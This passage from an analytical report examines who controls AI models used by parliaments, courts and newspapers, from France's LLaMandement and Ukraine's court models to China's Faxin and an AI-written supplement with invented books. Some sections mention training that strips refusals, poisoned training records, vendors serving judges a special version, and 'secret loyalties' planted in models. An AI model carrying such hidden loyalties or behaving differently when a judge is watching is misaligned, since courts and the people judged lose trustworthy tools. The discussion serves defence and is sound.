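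Even with this small share, training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Khursheed and colleagues got a model to abandon most of its refusals within 60 training steps. But a few thousand summaries are unlikely to change the model's general knowledge from pretraining. A court that fine-tuned Llama 2 on well-written judgments would get a model that writes like a judge but might still lack the ruling that restored the two-day rule.

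The base model's biases can also survive fine-tuning. Gesnouin and colleagues compared LLaMandement with the original Llama 2 on prompts about gender, ethnicity and politics, using English tests because few existed in French, and found that the two behaved similarly. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter version produced hurtful language in 0.34% of its answers about right-wing ideologies and 0.18% of those about left-wing ones. Afterwards the figures were 0.59% and 0.21%, so the gap between right and left grew a little. The rates are low, and Gesnouin and colleagues find the result reassuring. But the similarity also means that a French ministry accepted whatever political leanings an American company's model had.

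### Choosing the examples

The people who choose the training examples have more influence over a fine-tuned model than the technical details suggest. One amendment to the 2024 finance bill would have let employers pay staff who cycle or share cars to work up to €1,000 a year tax-free, instead of €800, and added a tax on tobacco to cover the lost revenue. An official could accurately summarise this as raising the commuting allowance, and one who disliked it could just as accurately call it a new tobacco tax. If thousands of examples used the less flattering description for opposition proposals, the model would learn to do the same, and nobody checking its summaries would find a false sentence.

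In the detention scene, an opposition member might propose an amendment restoring the two-day rule to the emergency law. A model trained on an interior ministry's summaries could describe it as "Amend the procedure for emergency detention". An aide with 300 amendments to read that night would probably skip the amendment.

Nothing suggests that French officials slanted their summaries. The tax administration published the training data along with the model, which few vendors do, so anyone can check.

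### How well it worked

Ten experienced drafters of tax legislation scored summaries of 30 amendments without knowing who or what had written them. Gesnouin and colleagues converted the average scores to a 20-point scale.

| Who or what wrote the summaries | Average score |
|---|---|
| Officials | 16.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, with sample summaries in its instructions | 15.5 |
| LLaMandement, 13 billion | 15.1 |
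| LLaMandement, 7 billion | 14.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, without samples | 13.9 |
| mT5, an older Google model | 4.9 |

With just a few good summaries in its instructions, the large model did slightly better than LLaMandement. Fine-tuning therefore saved money by getting nearly the same quality from a model less than a fifth of the size. A parliament that wants summaries in its own style may not need to train a model. The differences near the top of the table are uncertain, because the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 7 points.

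The scorers did the same kind of work as the officials who wrote the training examples, so they probably shared those officials' view of what matters in an amendment. The panel had no member of parliament to judge whether a summary fairly described what the amendment's proposer wanted. Rare bad summaries are also hard to detect from an average score. If one summary in a hundred left out the main point, 54 amendments to a bill like the 2024 budget would be affected.

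The finance ministry used LLaMandement on that bill and published the model's summaries from the first reading in the Senate. DGFiP, the tax administration, presented the project in conference slides as an exploration of what generative AI could do. It is unclear whether ministries still use the model. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so anyone building such a tool today would probably start from another model.

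### A ministry's model for judges

On 10 March 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026) that it would develop small language models for particular fields, including one to help courts draft decisions and handle cases faster. Beyond.pl, a Polish data-centre company, will provide the computing power for training. The Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA reported the plan (*У Мінцифри розробляють ШІ, який допомагатиме формувати проєкти судових рішень*).

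Ukraine's judges had already set limits on such a tool, which Supreme Court judge Bernaziuk (2026) listed in *Integration of AI into the Justice System of Ukraine*, a presentation to a Council of Europe working group. Eight days before the ministry's announcement, the Council of Judges had approved a commentary on the code of judicial ethics. It forbids using AI to suggest the outcome of a case or make a legal assessment of the facts, and it allows AI to prepare a judgment's reasoning only under effective judicial control. The Supreme Court's office bars its staff from using AI to draft judicial acts automatically. In July 2025 the Kyiv Court of Appeal quashed a judgment because AI had written its reasoning.

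A model that drafts whole decisions will therefore be acceptable only if "effective judicial control" works in practice in a busy courtroom. The judges wrote this condition and can enforce it on appeal, which gives them some power over a tool they are not building.

A draft resolution of the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine, *Про реалізацію експериментального проекту стосовно здійснення електронного судочинства* (2026), proposes a two-year experiment with certain traffic offences. According to Bernaziuk, the system would read police reports, look for errors and prepare a draft ruling, but a judge would always make the decision. It is unclear whether the cabinet has adopted the draft.

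The system would run inside the courts' own computer network. The State Judicial Administration, which manages the courts, would install it, but takes part only if it consents. The digital ministry coordinates the project, and the National Police would supply anonymised records of traffic offences from 2022 to 2024 for tuning the system. At the end, the police and the court administration would tell the ministry how the project went, and the ministry would report to the cabinet and propose any changes to the law.

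The police records are the weakest point, because the police are on one side of these cases. If the records contain mainly what officers alleged, the system will learn what a normal police report looks like. It could flag a missing date, but it would be unlikely to flag an officer's account as doubtful, which is the judge's job. In February 2026, Ukraine's state cybersecurity service published recommendations that address data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a system's training data. The police could skew the system without planting anything, by leaving out the cases that judges threw out. The courts could prevent this by adding their own final rulings to the records.

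A ministry has good reasons to train models for parliaments and courts. It has the engineers, and judges without a ministry model might paste case files into a public chatbot. The High Anti-Corruption Court has already banned its staff from uploading official documents to such services. The French think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2026) describes fears that cloud services will capture a public institution's internal data, and warns that public bodies have little capacity to supervise how elected members and their staff use AI.

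A locally built model addresses these fears about foreign companies. Beyond.pl's chief executive said in the Ukrainian announcement that states need AI they fully control. But a judge must also be independent of the rest of the state, including the police and the ministry that trained the model.

### Seven questions about control

To find out who really controls an institution's model, it helps to ask who chooses the base model, picks the training examples, holds the weights, runs the servers, approves updates, tests the result and pays for it all.

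Italy's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, is a useful comparison because it commissioned its own tools. In February 2024 one of its committees published *Utilizzare l'intelligenza artificiale a supporto del lavoro parlamentare*, a report on how AI could support parliamentary work. The Chamber also issued a call for proposals on using generative AI, *Manifestazione d'interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale generativa*. Eligible applicants included postgraduate researchers with a letter from a professor. Taglialatela's *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* describes the resulting pilot projects. Norma handles complex documents, DepuChat answers citizens' questions, and others help to draft bills and amendments. The projects rely on certified data and human oversight.

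A post on an Italian hacking forum, *Intelligenza artificiale nel parlamento italiano*, credits the drafting tool to the universities of Bologna and Turin, Luiss University and the national research council. It credits DepuChat to the universities of Roma Tre and Florence. If the post is right, most of the builders depend on public money, but none is a ministry whose bills the deputies examine.

| Question | France: LLaMandement | Ukraine: court models | Italy: the Chamber's tools |
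|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the base model? | Tax administration | Apparently the digital ministry | Unclear |
| Who picks the training examples? | Tax administration, from ministers' files | For traffic cases, the police supply them | Probably the builders, from the Chamber's data |
| Who holds the weights? | Tax administration, but anyone can download them | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who runs the servers? | Probably the tax administration | A Polish company for training, the courts' network for traffic cases | Unclear |
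| Who approves updates? | Probably the tax administration | Unclear | Probably the Chamber |
| Who tests the result? | Ten tax drafters | The ministry, with reports from the police and the court administration | The Chamber, in pilot projects |
| Who pays? | Tax administration | For traffic cases, the state budget, foreign aid and other lawful sources | Probably the Chamber |

In France, the finance ministry controls almost every step, which is acceptable as long as the model serves ministers. The same control would be a problem in Ukraine, where the model is meant for judges. Italy's arrangement is the best of the three on paper, but some important details are unclear. If the Chamber's tools send every question to a large company's model over the internet, deputies depend on that company much as US congressional offices depend on the companies that provide their chatbots.

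Outages and biased models require different safeguards. Whoever runs or pays for the servers can cause an outage, perhaps by cutting the budget in a year when a court has ruled against the ministry. Whoever picks the training examples or approves the updates can bias the model, and if the same body also tests it, nobody else is likely to notice.

A court or parliament with a limited budget should start by getting a copy of the weights. It can then keep using the version it tested and decline an update it doesn't trust, even if a ministry trained the original. The French Parliament has no say over how the tax administration changes LLaMandement next, but it could download the published version and test it on amendments it chooses. A court could also test models cheaply by keeping a secret set of a few hundred decided cases, including some that the police lost, and running every new version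 on them before any judge uses it.

Schneier and Sanders would accept judges choosing their own AI tools, but they worry about a large technology company's product dominating the judiciary. A ministry's product could become dominant more easily, since it would probably be free to the courts and officially approved.

### Several institutions on one base model

Ukraine's digital ministry is also building a national language model, with the phone company Kyivstar. According to the OECD's *National Large Language Model* (2026), the aim is to make up for the lack of Ukrainian in current AI tools. The ministry says that AI assistants across the public sector and business will run on the model, and has asked companies, universities and cultural bodies for Ukrainian texts to train it on (*Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence*, 2026). razomua.media's *Kyivstar and the Ministry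 of Digital Transformation to launch national LLM* lists public administration and defence among its planned uses. Bernaziuk expects the courts to benefit too, because they could process sensitive documents in a closed local system.

The ministry describes the small court models as parallel work and has not said whether they will share the national model's base. If they do, a judge, a ministry lawyer and an army officer could all be using versions of the same model. SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* reported that Ukraine is working with the chip company Nvidia on a state computing centre called the AI Factory. Their systems might all run there, in which case an outage could stop them all at once.

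Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, offer a first measurement of how alike the errors of models related in this way are. They studied models that compare two answers to a question and choose the better one. In one experiment they trained two copies of a small Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, with the same method, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

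The errors of the two resulting models had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, depending on how the researchers worded the task. The average between different models was 0.24. Adding the second copy to a panel raised its effective number of votes by only 0.11. Applying Kish's formula to four institutions gives an idea of the scale. If each used a version of one base model and the correlation was 0.375, they would be worth

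4 / (1 + 3 × 0.375) ≈ 1.9

independent votes. With four different base models and a correlation of 0.24, they would be worth about 2.3. Separate base models are better, but neither arrangement comes close to four.

The two copies had the same training data, whereas a court would tune its model on judgments and a police force on custody records. The errors of those two models would probably differ more, particularly if one set of examples covered something the other omitted. If only the court's examples included the later ruling on detention, the court's model could be right when the police model was wrong. That advantage disappears if a ministry prepares both sets of examples.

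Other results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that light training leaves most shared errors in place. When they trained three different base models with the same reward method, the average correlation between the models' errors fell only from 0.174 to 0.153. The training ran for just 100 steps on about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence of what 15,000 would do. Overlap also varies between uses of the same base model. When the researchers gave one model two differently worded tasks, its errors were less alike than those of different models on one set of questions, but more alike on another.

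The small models were also poor at the task, choosing the better answer a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. Some of their errors were probably close to random, which keeps correlations low. The three leading commercial models the researchers tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. More accurate models had more similar errors, as Kim and colleagues and Kohli also found, so replacing a shared national model with several leading ones might not make institutions' mistakes more independent.

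Pairs of one leading commercial model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. A legislature using a commercial model and a court using its own small one might therefore catch many of each other's mistakes, but the court's assistant would be much less reliable.

A single national base model is clearly more vulnerable to deliberate tampering than several commercial ones, because a plotter would need only one team at a ministry or its contractor. Each institution's own fine-tuning would probably not remove the tampering. The simplest protection is for the court and the legislature to start from different published models, even if the ministry's engineers do the rest of the work. Such models are often free to download.

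## Models that courts control themselves

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, introduced an AI model called Faxin in November 2024. Because the model belongs to the court system, Chinese judges don't have to rely on one built by a ministry, as Ukraine's judges may have to. This protects them from influence by ministry engineers, but it gives the leaders of the court system a new way to influence every judge below them.

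### How China's courts use AI

According to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), the top court's publishing house managed the development of Faxin, while Tsinghua University and Modelbest, a company with roots in the university, did the technical work. They started from MiniCPM, a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The training data came from four databases that the top court runs. These databases contain almost 160 million judgments, a much more selective set of edited cases, a library of laws and academic writing, and guidance for court staff on how to apply the law. The top court therefore chose most of the examples used to turn a general model into a legal one.

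At the launch, the editor-in-chief of the publishing house said that Faxin would help keep the technology and its data safe and under control, according to Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024). Officials also expected it to speed up paperwork. Faxin's marketing material promises "a correct political orientation", and the top court's 2022 rules require judicial AI to follow the Socialist Core Values, the state's official moral code.

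Chinese courts also have tools that find earlier cases similar to the one a judge is hearing, including a national system called Same Type Case Reference (Ferrari, 2026). According to a 2023 official report cited by Sprick, more than 97% of Chinese courts had software that automatically sends judges such cases, and 91% used "smart sentencing" tools. These percentages are shares of courts, so they do not show how often judges follow the suggestions.

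Most published results are about speed. Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, after their court built its own AI system (Zheng, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, 2026). The Hainan High People's Court reports that it now produces judgments in half the time (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *China AI Justice Atlas*, 2025). The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described a judge who generated more than 70% of a draft judgment with one click and found its reasoning and outcome highly satisfactory.

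The courts supplied most of these figures themselves, and none measures whether judges now decide cases differently. The figures do show that judges have little time to disagree with a draft. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year and handles 744 cases has less than three hours for each, including the hearing.

Officially, judges in China still decide cases. In March 2026 Zhang Jun, the president of the top court, said that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear responsibility (Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026)). This rule may unintentionally encourage judges to follow the system's recommendations, because a judge who follows a wrong recommendation can at least point to the system, while one who departs from it and is wrong has nothing else to blame. Sprick expects judges to be most tempted to share responsibility with AI in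 politically sensitive cases, where the system is most likely to reflect political preferences.

The tools may also be better at describing what judges usually do than at finding the law. LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI, found that models predicted sentences very well but did much worse when they had to cite or apply specific articles of law. In one question from the state judicial exam, the model must pick which of four phrases is not part of the socialist rule of law, and the correct answer is "openness and fairness". The question tests knowledge of an official list and does not imply that judges should be unfair, but a model that does well on it has learned the official wording. Sprick could not find out how the top court tested Faxin.

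### Like cases treated alike

There is a good argument for making judges' decisions more consistent. Two people who did the same thing should get similar sentences, even if they live in different provinces. A judge in a small town may also be under pressure from the mayor or the biggest employer. If a national system shows that judges elsewhere decided similar cases against the outcome she is being pushed toward, she has a reason to resist, and a supervisor has a reason to ask questions if she gives in.

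The Star's *China's courts use data analytics and blockchain evidence storage* (2021) reports that China's courts made a similar case in 2021, when they introduced changes to monitor judges, streamline procedures and raise the courts' credibility. American academics quoted in the article thought the changes might look fairer but would also centralise political power. Both could be true, because the local loyalties that shield a corrupt mayor can also protect people from the capital's orders.

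Suppose the interior minister had held the forty strike leaders in forty different towns, and each had applied to a local judge for release. If every judge works alone and has an even chance of finding the later ruling that restored the two-day rule, about twenty prisoners go free and twenty stay in their cells, which is a poor way to treat forty people with the same case. If all forty judges instead rely on one tool that has a one-in-ten chance of lacking the ruling, then nine times out of ten all the prisoners go free, and one time in ten none do. On average, four prisoners are wrongly held instead of twenty.

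But one time in ten, all forty lose. If the judges had worked independently, the chance of that would have been

0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 0.000000000001,

or about one in a trillion. Real judges have had similar training and would miss some of the same things, so the true chance would be much higher than that, but probably still far below one in ten. The difference matters because a few releases would help the other prisoners too. Their lawyers could cite the ruling that freed the first group, and an appeal court could settle the question. When every judge refuses, no conflicting decision alerts anyone to the mistake.

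A court could make judges' decisions even more alike by using software that warns them when a draft departs from the usual outcome. Suppose judges had refused release in 95 of the last 100 detention cases, most of them decided before the later ruling. The software would warn the judge who had found the ruling, but not those who had missed it. If only she sees the warning, she can check her reasoning and go ahead, but if the president of her court sees it too, she has to justify herself to someone who may influence her career.

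One product can easily combine help for judges with supervision. Judges in Suzhou use an assistant that reviews case files, drafts documents and also includes online supervision of hearings, according to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts*.

### Two kinds of judicial independence

Judicial independence can mean that ministers, legislators and the police cannot tell a court what to decide. It can also mean that each judge can decide a case without instructions from other judges, including senior ones. This second kind protects a judge when she weighs evidence or answers a legal question that no higher court has settled, but she must still follow higher courts' rulings.

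A model run by the courts protects the judiciary from other branches, because a ministry can no longer choose the training examples or withdraw the service. But it can make judges less independent of one another if court leaders choose the model and can see who departs from its suggestions. That also makes the judiciary easier for the government to influence. A government that wanted hundreds of judges to interpret emergency powers broadly would need to influence only the few people who control their shared model, and those people may owe their positions to the government. In China, the courts' control of the model offers little protection from the state because, as Sprick argues, the technology strengthens political control over the judiciary.

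### Three other ways to divide control

Judges elsewhere are also trying to keep control of their AI tools. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October. The Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) in June. For the US federal courts, *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026), by Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and Stanford doctoral student Olivia Martin, proposes a secure testing environment where judges could compare models from several companies.

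| Question | England and Wales | India's draft rules | Ho and Martin's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the tool? | A steering group, with the lead judge for AI | Bodies led by judges, at the Supreme Court and each High Court | The judiciary, through its own contracts with vendors |
| Which uses are barred? | Deciding a case, or using output that the judge has not checked | Deciding a case, scoring people's risk of reoffending or fleeing, predicting behaviour, monitoring judges unless a law allows it | At first, anything involving confidential records |
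| How many models can a judge choose from? | Approved tools only, with Microsoft's Copilot Chat as the main general one | Those that the Supreme Court or the judge's High Court approves | Several leading models, side by side |

#### England and Wales

The steering group is the only route for overseeing the development, testing and use of AI tools, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). This makes it easy to withdraw a faulty tool quickly, but it also exposes every judge who uses a tool to any fault the group overlooks. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* reported that earlier guidance drew attention to Copilot Chat, so many judges probably use the same model.

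The courts are fairly independent of the government in setting these rules. In December 2025 a justice minister, Baroness Levitt, told Parliament that the independent judiciary had its own procedures for AI (Parallel Parliament's *Courts*, 2025). The courts are less independent in running the tools, because judges work with the Ministry of Justice and its courts service, which has spent more than £1 billion on digital reform (TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System*, 2026). Judges approve the tools but may depend on the ministry's money and technical staff.

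Judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, could do this when he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023, because he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. The judge in the detention scene could not, because she did not know about the later ruling. Checking a summary against the emergency law would have confirmed the wrong answer. The judiciary's guidance offers better protection here. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* notes that the guidance accepts AI for summaries but warns against using it for legal research or analysis.

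#### India

India's draft bars more uses of AI than the English statement, and some of its prohibitions directly protect individual judges. It bans using AI to monitor judges continuously or in ways that compromise the confidentiality of their deliberations. The draft calls these prohibitions absolute, but it exempts monitoring that a law specifically authorises, so parliament could pass a law allowing it. The draft also permits analytical tools for assessing court performance. A report on how quickly each judge finishes cases would probably count as performance assessment, though a judge might well experience it as monitoring.

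The draft also prohibits opaque or unexplainable AI in any matter that affects someone's liberty. It counts a system as explainable if the system can give an account of its reasoning that a non-specialist can understand. Any chatbot can write such an account, whether or not the account matches how the model reached its answer, so the prohibition may not keep language models out of detention cases.

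In India, control would be more concentrated than the number of committees suggests. A permanent body at the Supreme Court would set minimum standards for all courts. It would have at least twelve members, including six judges and an official from the information technology ministry. The chief justice would nominate all but two of them. Audits would take place inside the courts, and the rules forbid sharing a system's code or data with any outside auditor. This keeps ministries and vendors from interfering, but it leaves nobody outside the courts to notice if their leaders bias a model.

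The draft's best feature for independence among judges is that each High Court can approve its own systems. Kerala's judges could use a different model from Delhi's, and lawyers in one state could point out that a court in another had reached a different answer. But the national body aims for a harmonised approach, and administrative tools that resemble an approved one get faster approval. Both will encourage courts to buy the same tools.

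Chief Justice Surya Kant said at Oxford in June that serious efforts were under way to explore an indigenous AI system for the judiciary, according to The Pioneer's *Considerable emphasis on Swadeshi jurisprudence* (2026). He wants Indian courts to draw on Indian values, languages and conditions instead of relying only on imported models. An indigenous system would make the courts less dependent on foreign companies, but if they all used the same one, it would also reduce the differences between High Courts. The regulations were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi news site Jagran (2026).

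To deal with shared outages, the draft also requires every High Court to have a plan for continuing its work by hand if an AI system fails, and to test the plan regularly.

#### A testing environment with several models

Ho and Martin begin with the poor options US judges now have for using AI. About 20% of the federal judges in the survey described earlier forbid AI in their chambers, 18% discourage it, and nearly a quarter have no policy. The others may use personal accounts or the AI built into legal research services.

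Their alternative would let judges use models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through a single interface run by the judiciary. A judge could send the same question to several models, inspect their sources and check their answers against a case whose outcome she knows. The system would record which version of each model gave the answer, because an update might change the answer a month later. Stanford already runs something similar for almost 40,000 students and staff. Running it takes one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

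Comparing models would help judges learn the models' weaknesses before relying on them in real cases. When Ho and Martin tested a model on questions from a case about TikTok, they included one that misstated an earlier Supreme Court holding. The model treated the false holding as true and based its answer on it. A judge who saw this in a test would be more careful with the next confident answer. But comparison would not reveal a mistake that every model made, and the best models tend to make the same mistakes.

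Ho and Martin also want contracts that limit a vendor's ability to recognise judges and treat them differently. They recall that Uber once identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with cars that never arrived. An AI company with a case before the courts could likewise give judges a version of its model without the faults at issue. Such contracts would also make it harder for anyone to plant a secret loyalty in a model that takes effect only when a judge is asking.

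Some courts already have a simpler version. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) runs a sandbox in its own Microsoft cloud, but the sandbox's main tool is based on ChatGPT, according to NCSC's *AI sandbox*. The sandbox protects confidential documents but doesn't give judges much variety of models.

A court could also build its own model. South Korea's Supreme Court is building one for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that US courts have the staff for this. US courts would also have to start from smaller, open models, and their models might fall behind the leading commercial ones.

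### Letting each judge choose

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI in a democracy should strengthen individual people instead of automating a central authority's decisions, so they worry more about a single dominant product than about judges choosing their own tools. They see consulting an AI model as comparable to consulting colleagues, which a judge can already do without telling anyone.

One AI product can become dominant in the courts without anyone ordering judges to use it. Learned Hand, an AI tool built for judges, is used by the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states. The company has also agreed to explore uses of AI with Los Angeles County's Superior Court, the country's biggest trial court (LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026)). The tool drafts orders and flags misleading claims by lawyers, among other things. Each court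 may have good reasons for buying it, but a fault in how it summarises detention law would affect every court that uses it.

Letting judges choose AI tools on their own also puts confidentiality at risk. Ho and Martin point out that even if a judge turns off model training in a personal account, the company may still keep her questions. If the company later has a case before her, it could search her past questions for clues about how she thinks. For similar reasons, Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court has called for dedicated platforms for courts (Bar & Bench's *Develop dedicated AI platforms for courts to protect confidentiality*).

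Quality would also be uneven, so a prisoner whose judge preferred a weak tool would have a worse chance than one whose judge preferred a better tool. Familiar products are not always the safest. When Ho's research group used AI tools to look for every federal crime in the US Code, Westlaw's AI survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. An earlier study that Ho co-wrote found that leading legal research products made things up in 17% to 33% of their answers.

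Judges who use the same tool can get different answers. In a dispute over luxury footwear, a lawyer relied on ChatGPT to claim that one brand was the best known for spiked shoes. When Judge Singh's office reworded the question, ChatGPT named other companies.

Letting judges choose their own models might not produce much variety either. The US judges in the survey preferred a few familiar legal research services, and judges who looked for the most accurate model would probably end up with similar ones. Court systems could get more variety by assigning models at random, as they do jurors. Suppose the forty judges in the detention example were divided at random among four models, each with a one in ten chance of lacking the later ruling. If the gaps were independent, all four models would lack it only 1 time in 10,000. Real models share many gaps, so the true chance would be higher. But whenever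 at least one model had the ruling, some prisoners would go free, and lawyers for the others could cite the freed prisoners' cases.

Assigning models by lot would still treat some people unequally until an appeal court settled the question. It would be easier to defend if every model had first passed the same tests and judges could consult the other models whenever they wanted. The judiciary could run those tests and negotiate the contracts centrally, as Ho and Martin propose, because a single judge cannot do either well. This would protect the courts from ministries and vendors while leaving each judge to decide which answer to believe.

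The judiciary would also hold the records of what judges asked the models. Ho and Martin's safeguards are mostly designed to keep vendors from seeing these records, but a court president who could read them would know which judge was considering release before she had decided. Court leaders need to know which models are unreliable, but they can learn that from monthly totals of how often judges rejected each model's answers, without the judges' names.

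## An AI-written supplement in two newspapers

In May 2025, two American newspapers with different owners recommended the same nonexistent books. This happened even though newspapers choose their own AI tools without central approval, and competing papers have good reason to point out each other's errors.

### How the false titles reached two cities

"Heat Index" was a supplement about summer activities that The Philadelphia Inquirer printed on 15 May 2025 and the Chicago Sun-Times printed on 18 May. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, put it together for King Features, a part of Hearst that sells comics, columns and ready-made supplements to newspapers. He acknowledged relying on AI without carefully checking the results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025).

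One article recommended 15 books, each by a real author. Ten of the titles were false, according to an apology by Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the Sun-Times (quoted in Belshaw, *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*). One of the false titles was "Tidewater", a climate novel attributed to Isabel Allende. An article on hammocks cited a professor whose research paper nobody could find.

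Several people could have caught this. Buscaglia told reporters he normally checked what AI gave him. King Features banned AI-written content, and he did not tell the company he had used AI. Chicago Public Media's spokesman told 404 Media that nobody there reviewed the section, because they assumed a newspaper publisher would have edited it (404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The circulation department had bought the section to save money, and Bell later listed her quick approval of the deal as one of five human mistakes, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The Inquirer's newsroom did not edit or produce the supplement either, although the paper's name was on the cover.

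The two papers had separate owners, editors and readers, but they shared a supplier. More editors in either newsroom would not have helped, because the pages never went through a newsroom. It isn't clear how many papers ran the supplement. King Features told the Inquirer that a "handful" of publications had used it, but according to an Associated Press report in the Philippine Daily Inquirer, the company said only these two did. Buscaglia did not know either. Futurism reported that he told 404 Media the content was meant to be "generic and national" and that writers never got a list of where it ran.

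The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the edition and removed the section from its electronic version. Its statement in Miller (2025), *Sun-Times in AI flap*, also promised to label licensed material and hold it to the same standards as the paper's own. A new standards team now reviews such material with newsroom editors. The Inquirer's editor, Gabriel Escobar, said his paper was looking for better ways to vet supplements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI Usage Policy* (2025), updated that December, says the paper expects other news organisations whose work it publishes to follow compatible AI principles, and that it periodically reviews their policies and practice.

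The Chicago remedy, under which each paper reviews the content it buys, is better because it gives every paper its own chance to notice a made-up book title. A check of King Features' policies would have found nothing wrong, since the company already had a strict policy against AI-written content.

### Vendors, grants and lawsuits

Buscaglia reportedly used both ChatGPT and Claude (PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*), but using two vendors did not prevent the errors in the reading list. A library catalogue would have been more useful than either for checking the titles.

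Choosing a vendor also raises a problem for newspapers that courts seldom have, because newspapers report on the companies that sell them AI, and some take money from those companies or sue them. In October 2024 the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism, launched a programme with $10 million from OpenAI and Microsoft. Each company gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for its own products, according to the institute. Chicago Public Media and the Inquirer were among the first five members. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, joined later.

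The grants encourage rival newsrooms to build on the same two companies' products, and a newsroom that does so will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. The grants were unrelated to the supplement, and there is no evidence that they have softened anyone's coverage.

A newspaper can depend on an AI company and still fight it in court. The New York Times reportedly let its staff use tools from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI's models through a software connection, while it was in a legal battle with OpenAI (The Verge Today). Advance, which owns local papers in several states, sued the AI company Cohere in February 2025 over the use of its articles. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) found in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* that Advance was also one of the heaviest users of AI among American newspaper owners.

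Other papers sell AI companies the right to use their articles, and some do this while suing one of the buyer's competitors. The Times announced such a licence with Amazon in May 2025. A licence gives a paper income and some control over its work, but it may also let one paper's mistake reach its rivals. If the paper wrongly reports that the forty detentions are lawful, and a model draws on that article, a reporter at a competing paper may get the same error from the model and take it for independent confirmation.

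### House rules

Newsroom rules on AI usually apply to the staff, not the model, which mostly follows its vendor's behaviour specification. These rules can still protect the paper, but only if people know and follow them.

Russell and colleagues looked for public AI policies at 200 American news outlets whose articles a detection program had flagged as containing AI text. They found none at 186. Twelve outlets allowed AI under conditions, and two, the New York Post and the student paper Michigan Daily, prohibited it. Some of the 186 may have private rules that readers can't see. Chicago Public Media had only a draft policy when the supplement appeared, and even a finished staff policy would not have covered a freelancer working for another company.

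Competing news outlets have different rules on AI. In northeast Ohio, several outlets told WYSU (2026) that they were not using AI but were writing policies. Ideastream Public Media would consider AI only where it expanded what people could do and did not replace them. Four newsrooms declined to comment at their parent companies' request. In September 2026, The Austin Chronicle (2026) adopted a policy that limits AI to minor assistance, such as removing the background from a photograph for an illustration. If a widely used model had a secret loyalty, a paper with such a policy would be less exposed than its competitors.

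Shared templates reduce this variety. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, offers newsrooms a fill-in-the-blank model policy, and the policy of a small outlet, FāVS News, contains some of the same phrases. This copying does little harm, because the template includes human review and honest labelling. It would matter more if every newsroom copied the same blind spot. One may already exist, since CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of research, reports that these policies are poorly equipped to handle subtle biases in tools bought from outside.

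### A tool built on the paper's own archive

*Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program* (Chivers, 2025) describes Dewey, an AI assistant that the Inquirer built to search its archive. The newspaper split about 127,000 web articles and 200,000 digitised print articles, going back to 1978, into short passages. When a reporter asks a question, Dewey finds relevant passages, summarises them and links to the originals. Early versions invented facts and mixed up people with the same name, so the developers added strict filters for dates and authors.

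This gives the paper some independence. Two papers that search their own archives will often find different things, and a reporter can click through to the article behind an answer. If the Inquirer had covered the court ruling that restored the two-day rule, Dewey could find that coverage even if the model had never seen it in training. If the paper had not covered the ruling, it would be missing from the archive too.

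The Inquirer controls the archive, the filters and the reporters' screen, but not the model. Its assistant, Dewey, uses Microsoft's search service and OpenAI's technology, and its developers started from Microsoft's demonstration code. An outage at either company could stop Dewey, though reporters could still search the old way. The Inquirer has shared the code so that other papers can copy it. That will help small newsrooms, but a flaw in how the program ranks articles could hide the same kind of story in several archives at once.

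### What an editor's approval can do

The New York Times requires editors to review anything that staff produce with generative AI, and the Inquirer says that human journalists edit and vet every story it publishes with AI support. Some other papers seem to be less careful. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles that the detector had labelled as AI-generated. They relied on the detector's labels and could not tell who had read the articles before publication, so the figure shows that many invented claims got into print, but not how often editors approved them.

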